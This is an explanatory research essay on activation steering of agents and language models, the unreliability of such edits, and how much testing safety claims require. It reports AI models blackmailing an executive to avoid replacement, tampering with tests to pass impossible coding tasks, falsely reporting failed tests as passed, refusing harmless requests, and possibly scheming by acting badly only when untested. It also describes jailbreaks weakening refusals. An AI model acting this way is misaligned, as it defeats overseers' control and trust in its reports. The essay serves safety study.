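An edit that reaches only some of the mechanisms behind the old goal may work only some of the time. Suppose that, at a fork, three mechanisms each add 1 to the score for the old destination, and that redirecting a mechanism makes it add 1 to the score for the new destination instead. At temperature 1, the probability of heading for the new destination is:

| Mechanisms redirected | Score for old destination | Score for new destination | Probability of new destination |
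|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |

An edit that works 73% of the time could therefore have fully redirected two mechanisms out of three. Strengthening the edit might hide the problem at this fork, but the agent could still pursue the old goal wherever the third mechanism is more active. Deleting mechanisms changes the agent's behavior less than redirecting them. If researchers deleted two of the three, the remaining one would still send the agent to the old destination 73% of the time.

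The maze study suggests checking whether an edit has missed any mechanisms by comparing it with a change to the environment itself. If moving the cheese redirects the agent better than editing its activations does, the edit is probably incomplete. This check works when researchers can move the goal, but it is much harder to apply to an aim such as honesty, because there may be no simple change to the input that shows what a complete edit would achieve.

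An accurate probe does not necessarily give control over an agent. The Craftax probes were accurate but gave no control, while the Sokoban probe for box moves gave a good deal. To find out whether a probe gives control, researchers must push along its direction and see whether the agent does what they intended more often than it does with random vectors of the same size. The comparison with random vectors is essential because they sent the Sokoban agent down the long route in nearly a third of levels.

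None of these studies found a general-purpose search process and gave it an arbitrary new target. This is weak evidence against Wentworth's proposal for more capable systems, because most of the networks were small and had learned a single game. A language model has learned about a vast number of goals from text, which the Craftax researcher suggests could make it easier to redirect to a new one. A fair test would need to change a language model agent's goal, not just its next action, and then let it reason and act without further intervention.

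## How large and how consistent are steering effects in language models?

Most researchers who study steering in language models test whether a vector makes a model's answers more or less honest, flattering or power-seeking, and on how many inputs. That is an easier question than whether an edit can redirect an agent. The effects can be large, but they vary a lot between inputs, behaviours and models. They also look different depending on how researchers measure them.

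### Why measures of steering disagree

Many tests use questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. Researchers call the model's score for each answer a logit. The logit difference is

*m* = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

If no other answer has a real chance, the probability of the behaviour is σ(*m*), where σ is the function from the model of noisy choice. Suppose a vector adds exactly 1 to *m* on three inputs:

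| Logit difference | Probability of the behaviour | Does the likelier answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 1.8% to 4.7% | No |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 38% to 62% | Yes |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% to 99.3% | No |

The three effects are the same size when measured by logit difference, but the middle one is more than eight times as large as either of the others when measured by change in probability.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, turned the logit difference into a measure called steerability. They steered at seven strengths λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it equals

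Σ λ*m*(λ) / Σ λ² = Σ λ*m*(λ) / 7

If *m* rises by 0.8 for every unit of steering strength, steerability is 0.8. If *m* is highest without steering and falls equally at positive and negative strengths, steerability is zero, even though the vector clearly affects the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) mostly compared strength 1 with no steering. For an input of the second kind, that comparison would have shown a move in the wrong direction, while the slope would have shown no effect.

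Neither measure shows what a model writes when it can answer freely. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, therefore had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed a trait. An average of 70 could mean that every response showed the trait fairly strongly, or that 70% showed it fully and the rest not at all. For an agent that might take a harmful action, the most useful measure is the share of runs in which it takes that action.

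### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still move the logit difference opposite to the intended direction on some inputs. Researchers call these inputs anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, on 40 datasets. Most of the datasets were collections of questions that a language model had written to test for particular traits. For every behaviour, the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and on some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended. On several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. Where steering worked poorly overall, the inputs often fell into two separate clusters, as in a dataset about preferring immediate rewards.

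Corrigibility was one of the more encouraging cases. The typical input in that dataset had high steerability, and the inputs formed a single cluster, though a wide one. This agrees with the rise in consenting answers that Panickssery and colleagues reported. It is limited good news for oversight, because picking an answer that accepts correction is much easier than accepting correction in the middle of a task.

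Braun and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b on 36 datasets and found that about a third of all inputs were anti-steerable. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

An input can move the wrong way and still produce the wanted answer, so a third of inputs moving the wrong way does not mean that a third of answers are wrong. If a vector lowers the logit difference from 6 to 5, for example, the input counts as anti-steerable, but the model still gives the wanted answer more than 99% of the time. An input can also move the right way and still produce the unwanted answer almost every time, as in the first row of the table above.

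### Why a vector helps on one input and backfires on another

One cause is the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the wanted answer, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The easier letter was B for corrigibility and A for a dataset about whether a model knows that it is a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" generally worked better.

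Here the slope itself depended on the letter, which an ordinary preference for a letter would not cause. If a model always adds 2 to the score for A, it does so with and without steering, so the slope doesn't change. The answer format explained a large part of the variation between inputs on some datasets, while on others most of the variation remained unexplained.

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations. Averaging the differences between pairs of examples gives a useful vector only if the differences are alike. They measured this with cosine similarity:

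cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy example that contrasted left with right, the differences for the two pairs were (3, 0) and (1, 2), and their average was (2, 1). Their cosine similarities with that average are 0.89 and 0.80, so the average points in roughly the same direction as both differences.

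Now suppose the differences are (5, 0) and (−3, 2). Their average is (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.71 with the first and −0.20 with the second. For an input like the second, the wanted answer lies in the direction (−3, 2), so adding (1, 1) moves the activations slightly away from it. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

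Steering was more reliable when the steering direction better separated examples of a behaviour from examples of its opposite. A standard measure of this separation is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and the spread is 0.5, the measure is 4, and about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, assuming bell-shaped distributions. If the spread is 2, the measure is 1, and about 31% fall on the wrong side.

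Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.045) between how well steering worked and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but they did not divide the gap by the spread, so the two findings can both be right. A gap of 2 separates the examples much more clearly when the spread is 0.5 than when the spread is 2. In practice, it is better to check how consistent the differences are than how large their average is.

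*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a later master's thesis, attributes the unreliability to the method's simplicity. Adding one vector can only shift activations along a straight line, while a model may represent a behaviour in a more complicated way. For example, if agreeing with a user about politics and agreeing about arithmetic have separate representations, one vector for "flattery" may fit neither well. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation on one small model. Tan and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of the datasets were too small or too poor to produce a good vector.

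Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the examples used to make steering vectors, such as adding instructions or sample answers. None clearly worked best, even though vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which means some were almost at right angles. Two vectors with the same label and similar scores may therefore do quite different things inside the model.

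How well steering works also depends on how the model behaves before it is steered. Tan and colleagues made steering vectors under one prompt and applied them under others, including prompts that told the model to do the opposite. Vectors that worked well in the original setting mostly kept working, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for safety, because people often want to steer a model when its usual behaviour has changed.

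### Some behaviours and models respond better than others

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models they tested (a rank correlation of 0.77). But two models are a small sample, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues found large differences between models when they tested other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families (*Steering off Course*, 2025).

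A method called DoLa compares a model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier layer, on the assumption that facts emerge in later layers. It raised the oldest Llama model's accuracy at picking the true answer from 26% to 32%. Most of the other nine models gained little or nothing, and Qwen 2 72B's accuracy fell from 44% to 39%.

The researchers also tested function vectors, which are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To make one, they record the activity of selected parts of the model while it processes examples such as countries paired with their capitals. They then add the result to the model's activations on a prompt that has no examples and check whether the model still names the capital. With the default settings, this recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five real examples in 20% of combinations of model and task. Searching for the best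 settings raised this share to 52%. For task vectors, a similar method that replaces activations instead of adding to them, the share was 35%.

These figures are on the high side because they use the best layer for each combination. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, numbers of layers and other design features, but found no clear pattern in which models responded. Their results show that success on a handful of models is a poor guide to the rest, but not that contrastive activation addition fails on most models, since they did not test it.

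Bas and Novak compared types of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, using vectors made with the method from Anthropic's 2025 persona-vector study. A persona vector represents a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers then compute the vector as a difference in average activations, as in contrastive activation addition, and pick the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that later training has introduced.

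The table gives the average trait scores under steering and under a prompt that told the same model what to be:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. The pattern fits that, though their results don't all rank the behaviours in the same order. When they varied the steering strength, stock characters and matters of style had the highest peak scores, and personality traits peaked lower. These scores measure how well steering *produces* a trait. For hallucination, steering raised the score by more than 60 points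 over prompting, which shows how easily someone could make a model worse but is weak evidence of how well subtracting the vector would improve it.

### Harmful behaviour before and after steering

The counts of anti-steerable inputs come from tests in which small chat models released in 2023 and 2024 answered multiple-choice questions. Newer studies have steered stronger models while they act, and some effects are much larger than those results might suggest.

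Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt it, then used the model's activations to make a vector for that emotion. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by another AI system and knew a compromising secret about the executive responsible. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not solve honestly.

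Some vectors had less predictable effects. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail would have seen the stronger steering as an improvement. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, even though making a model less nervous sounds much like making it calmer.

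*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller figures for three open models. The researchers made a vector for "this task is going badly" from 1,774 short stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano. None of the stories involved cheating. They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by tampering with them. On one such task, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. When the researchers subtracted the vector, scaled to a quarter of the typical activation size, it cheated in 39%. A random vector made no difference. Subtracting a "desperation" vector lowered the rate to 64%, and subtracting one for nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to cheating, lowered it to 83%.

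At this strength the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. The edit seems to have made the model slower to give up on honest methods, and there is little reason to think it removed a goal of passing the tests.

Vectors made without examples of cheating can reduce cheating, which is encouraging because nobody can collect examples of every bad behaviour in advance. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) similarly reports that ready-made persona vectors work about as well against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as vectors aimed specifically at it.

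Two less formal experiments tested whether steering with emotion vectors changes how often other models blackmail. A forum post, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, reports a large drop with the "calm" vector, and its author was about 80% confident that the effect was real. The same experiment found another direction that carried information about the behaviour but barely changed it when used for steering, as also happened with game-playing agents. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma4-31B, found only a small drop.

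Because these experiments start from very different rates, it helps to compare changes in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which play the same role as the logit difference:

| Model and intervention | Before | After | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, less "going badly" | 97% | 39% | −3.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on another task, more "going badly" | 41% | 87% | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, less "going badly" | 18.7% | 4.0% | −1.7 |
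| Gemma-4-31B, less "going badly" | 42% | 20% | −1.1 |
| Forum experiment, more "calm" | 67% | 13% | −2.6 |
| *Gemotions*, more "calm" | 86% | 82% | −0.3 |

The steering strengths differ between experiments, so these results can't be used to rank models. *Gemotions* attributes its narrow range of results to the high starting rate. That could explain why adding "desperate" raised blackmail by only 3 points, since the rate was already 86%. But the rate had plenty of room to fall, so the high start can't explain why adding "calm" lowered it by only 4 points.

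A different kind of saturation may have occurred in GPT-OSS-20B. Subtracting the "going badly" vector reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the model's failing runs were already so high on this measure that raising it further changed nothing. On another task with Gemma, steering had no effect in either direction. The instructions did not make clear whether copying a competitor's work was forbidden, so the model may not have treated it as cheating.

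We therefore learn more from the newer evidence about how large steering effects can be than about how consistent they are. The drop from 97% to 39% comes from many runs of a single programming task, so it doesn't show on what share of tasks the same vector would do nothing or backfire. It also doesn't show that the "going badly" state causes most cheating in ordinary use. The natural rise before Qwen cheated was only about a tenth of the amount the researchers added or removed.

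### Too much steering

If a moderate dose leaves 39% of the cheating, the obvious next step is to increase it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did, on the same task:

| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies to a failed test that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

The last column covers only runs without cheating. At the highest strength, the model stopped cheating because it no longer detected that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after a message that the test had failed. The middle column alone would make the highest strength look best.

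Ordinary checks would not have revealed that the model had lost track of its own failures. At the same steering strength, it solved a solvable version of the task in all 20 attempts, since believing it had passed did no harm when the belief was true. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 5.8 points, a noticeable drop but not one from which this specific problem could be inferred.

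Bas and Novak found that as they increased steering strength, trait scores first rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with roughly 80 and 88 for prompted responses. A well-chosen strength might do less harm than these averages suggest. In their test with a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

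This limits how far stronger steering can make up for unreliable steering. If the differences between examples point in several directions, adding a larger multiple of their average moves the anti-steerable inputs further from the intended behavior, even as it moves the rest closer. The model's output may also become incoherent well before every input has responded.

### Side effects that appear only under attack

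Even moderate steering can change more than the behavior it targets. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested whether the vectors damaged the model's general abilities, its refusal of truly harmful requests, or its refusal of those requests when they came with a jailbreak, text written to get around a model's safeguards.

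One study tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. It adapted most of the methods to protect proper refusals by including examples of them when making the vector. The remaining method takes the direction for mistaken refusals, removes the part that lies along the direction for proper ones, and uses what is left. For example, if the direction for mistaken refusals were (3, 2) and the direction for proper ones were (1, 0), the method would use (0, 2).

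The geometric method succeeded by the usual standards. In Llama-8B, it raised the share of harmless requests answered on a difficult test from 43% to 100%. The model mostly kept its general abilities, and its safety score on harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. With jailbreaks, however, the safety score fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

The safety score under jailbreaks fell by between 0.05 and 0.30 in all 20 combinations of method and model. The combination with the smallest fall also cut Qwen-7B's score on a general knowledge test by 29 points and badly damaged its fluency. A fall in every combination is hard to attribute to chance. All four models are small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones with stronger safeguards, but it shows that a vector can pass tests of related behaviour on plain requests and still weaken that behaviour under jailbreaks.

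A possible explanation is that the unsteered models refuse harmful requests with a margin. Suppose a model refuses when a request scores above 0, a plain harmful request scores 5, and the same request with a jailbreak scores 1. A steering vector that lowers each score by 2 leaves the plain request at 3, so the model still refuses it, but moves the jailbroken one to −1, so the model no longer does. Tests that use only plain requests would miss this weakening of refusal.

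### Models that recover while being steered

Later layers and later tokens can also counteract an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They chose topics using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. They then strengthened one feature at every token.

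Usually the steered model went off topic and stayed there. But sometimes Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. It restarted in 7.4% of responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models recovered this way in under 1% of responses. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart.

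The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero cut the share of responses with a restart by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and visible recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar strength did not reduce recoveries. So these features contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still happened without them.

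Reading off-topic text is enough to explain the restart itself, without assuming that the model detects the tampering. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded.

The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers measured how well the steered model stayed on topic. Its answers scored 8.7 out of 100 with no earlier text, 30.4 after on-topic text written by an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from some process inside the model that counteracts the steering.

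A 3.8% recovery rate is too low to explain much of the unreliability of steering, though it counts only recoveries that the model announces. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that also counted gradual returns to the topic, but dropped it because it scored them far more generously than people did. The rate also depends on the prompt. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it visibly recovered in 14.8% of cases.

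In earlier work, contrastive activation addition became less effective as models grew. If that trend continues, results from small models may overstate how well simple vectors work on large ones, though the effects on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that steering can still change a large model's behaviour. In the experiments where models recovered from steering, the vectors pushed them towards irrelevant topics, and any user would want them to return to the question. Those experiments don't show whether a model would also overcome a vector meant to make it honest, but an agent that reasons at length before acting would have many more chances to do so.

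## How reliable must an intervention be before safety can rest on it?

How reliable an intervention must be depends on what the model is used for. Subtracting the "going badly" vector cut GPT-OSS-20B's cheating from 18.7% of runs to 4.0%. That rate might be acceptable to a teacher who uses the model to draft practice exercises, but it would not be acceptable to a bank that lets the model move customers' money.

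### What the tolerable failure rate depends on

Suppose an agent has *n* opportunities to fail and fails with probability *p* at each one. Other safeguards catch a share *c* of the failures before they do damage, and each failure that gets through does harm *H* on average. Then

expected harm = *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*

Reversibility enters through *H*, since damage that people can undo costs less. If people will accept an expected harm of at most *T*, the highest tolerable failure rate is

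*p* = *T* / (*n* × (1 − *c*) × *H*)

Suppose an edited agent sorts 10,000 customer emails a month, and each misfiled email wastes $0.50 of an employee's time. With no other safeguards, a 2% failure rate costs $100 a month. If the agent saves the company $2,000 a month before counting mistakes, it is worth using as long as it misfiles less than 40% of emails, so an edit that works 70% of the time would be good enough.

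Now suppose agents run hospital computer systems and take 10 million actions a year that could destroy patient records, at a cost of $10 billion per failure. If the public accepts an expected loss of $1 million a year, the agents may fail on at most 1 action in 100 billion. A monitor that blocks 99% of failures raises the limit to 1 in a billion. If backups also reduce the damage to $100 million, the limit rises to 1 in 10 million. With both safeguards, the edit can fail 10,000 times as often, provided the monitor does catch 99% of these agents' failures.

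A society can absorb a million losses of $10,000 but may not recover from a single loss of $10 billion, yet the two count equally in a calculation of expected harm. For irreversible disasters, it makes sense to limit the probability that one ever happens as well as the expected harm.

Whether an intervention is reliable enough also depends on the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. By the same reasoning, an edited model that cheats in 4.0% of runs is better than an unedited one that cheats in 18.7%. But this is a reason to deploy the edited model only if the unedited one would otherwise be used. If nobody has to run either model, deploying the edited one adds the risk from the 4.0% of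 runs in which it cheats.

The failure rate also needs a unit. Littlewood and Strigini list several, including failures per hour, failures per demand (for an emergency system that acts only when something else goes wrong) and the probability of completing a whole mission. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. An AI agent's failure rate can differ by a factor of thousands depending on whether it is measured per token, per action or per task.

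### Small failure rates over long tasks

If each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula for computers that control aircraft and power plants. It gives the following chances of getting through a task without any failure:

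| Failure rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If failures are independent across steps, an edit that holds at 99.9% of steps has about a 37% chance of lasting through 1,000 steps. To have a 99% chance of lasting that long, it can fail at only about 1 step in 100,000.

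Agents reach such numbers quickly. An agent that acts once a minute takes 480 actions in an eight-hour day. If each action succeeds 99.9% of the time, the agent gets through about 62% of days without a failure. The numbers are much larger if we count tokens instead of actions. The model that Okcu and colleagues studied typically wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before a single move in a small grid.

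Aircraft software can require extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli consider a system that processes ten inputs a second and whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. It handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so it can fail on no more than about 3 in every million billion inputs. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a failure rate of one in a billion per flying hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

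These calculations assume that steps fail independently, which is often wrong for edits. Suppose an edit fails at every step of one task in 1,000 and never fails in the others. Its failure rate per step is still 1 in 1,000, but 99.9% of 1,000-step tasks are faultless, compared with 37% under independence. An edit whose failures cluster like this is far safer than one with independent failures if a single failure is enough for disaster. It may be more dangerous, though, if people can repair isolated failures but not a whole task spent pursuing the wrong goal.

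It is usually worse for copies of a model to fail together than independently. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an edited agent, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, staff deal with about ten a day. If all the copies fail together whenever a certain kind of web page appears, staff face 10,000 failures at once, on average once every three years or so, and none in between. The expected number of failures is the same, but a review team large enough for ten cases would be overwhelmed.

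The failure rate may also change during a task, for example as an agent's context fills with its own earlier text, so a lack of failures in the first ten minutes is weak evidence about the tenth hour. Butler and Finelli observe that when the rate changes, testers need a separate estimate for each stage, which takes even more testing.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose testers run an edited agent *n* times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence, which is approximately

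*p* = 3 / *n*

If an intervention succeeds in all n independent test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln(0.05). After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Testers need about 3 million clean runs to bound it at one in a million. The steered Qwen model that solved a solvable programming task in all 20 attempts could still fail up to 14% of the time.

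Testing is still useful after one failure, though the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Good systems can also fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of one in a million would complete 3 million runs without a failure only 5% of the time. Even a model with a tenth of that failure rate would do so only about 74% of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the question through degrees of belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and who has watched it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

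*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system's estimated chance of surviving the next 10 hours is 99%. The estimate falls to 50% for the next 1,000 hours and 10% for the next 9,000. By the same reasoning, someone who wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must first observe it do so for that long.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long that sort of testing takes. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission, testers running one machine would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 machines. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten machines.

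Language models are much easier to copy than aircraft computers, so more trials can be run at once. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour-long task, that would take about 342 years on one copy of a model but only 125 days on 1,000 copies, which is expensive but possible for some behaviours. A bound of one in 100 billion, as in the hospital example, would take 300 billion trials without a failure, which puts it out of reach by this method.

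Someone also has to decide whether each run was clean. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, 3 million trials will leave people with 3,000 false alarms to read. If it overlooks half of the real failures, the number of trials needed doubles. Butler and Finelli similarly noted that, with ordinary software, checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Their calculations also suggest that testing takes less time when a system has fewer opportunities to fail. If a system received one input a day, and testers could run ten inputs a second, the expected wait would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. If a developer lets an agent take dangerous actions only rarely, the tolerable failure rate per action therefore rises and testing becomes more feasible.

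### Why fixes and track records add little

When a test reveals a failure, developers fix the fault and test again. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system that failed 130 times in testing, with repairs along the way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time.

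A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. Only a long run of clean tests after the repair can give confidence that it did no damage. The same applies when researchers adjust a steering vector after a failure, because any clean runs from before the adjustment tested a different system.

Strong prior evidence could reduce the need for testing. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds that the system will last a million hours. The observer has to be almost convinced that it will last that long before the tests begin.

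Engineers who build bridges or engines can get some of that confidence by making parts stronger than necessary, or by changing a trusted design only slightly. These arguments carry over poorly to software, where an unusual combination of inputs can cause a failure even when nothing is under heavy load. They also carry over poorly to steering. Models steered with the vectors that Goyal and Daumé tested still refused most plain harmful requests, but a jailbreak exposed the damage.

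A developer's track record gives only limited assurance about its next model. If a method has succeeded in all *n* attempts so far, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight safe models in a row, that is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way. New AI models usually have abilities that their predecessors lacked.

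Mathematical proof avoids some of these problems, but a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings. Nobody has a formal description of what it means for a language model to pursue the intended goal in an open-ended task.

### Matching the tests to the conditions of use

The 3/*n* rule holds only if testers draw their trials from the conditions in which people will use the system. A million failure-free answers to exam questions are weak evidence of how an agent with access to a company's email will behave. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other.

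OpenAI has tried to make tests more representative by replaying real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers take de-identified conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off at some point, and have the new model write the next response. A large enough sample of past conversations should include most common situations, so coverage becomes largely a matter of sample size.

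OpenAI describes the method as representative only of risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic, and considers targeted tests better suited to extremely rare behaviour. Targeted tests can show that a failure is possible and how a model behaves once the situation arises, but estimating a failure rate also requires an estimate of how often that situation arises. The method also can't cover tasks that people will give only to a more capable model, because it relies on past conversations.

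The rule fails if the model can recognise tests. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that behavioural tests cannot give strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions only rarely. Even three million clean trials might show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that models are considerably less aware of being tested when the conversations resemble deployment. That weakens the objection for ordinary conversations, but a sample of those is unlikely to include a rare opportunity to do great damage.

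### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Testers can sometimes estimate the rate of a failure without waiting for it to happen. A model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still have a small, measurable probability of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a modest number of queries, then extrapolate from the largest values to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

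The extrapolation relies on a regularity in the extremes of many distributions. For each query with elicitation probability *p*, the researchers calculate a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Among the riskiest queries, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores and then extended.

An example shows what this means. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

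| Riskiest share of queries | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

A test that ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not produce the harmful answer. But the forecast implies that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries per substance, and the researchers then made forecasts for two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

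Across all the settings tested, the average error was larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most for safety because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries score highest, and they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. The attackers in these experiments didn't adapt to the model's answers. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but may differ from the probability of any useful harmful answer. The method still extends testing about a hundredfold, which is valuable when each trial takes a lot of resources. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements after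 editing a model, because anti-steerable inputs could make the worst cases worse even if the average improves.

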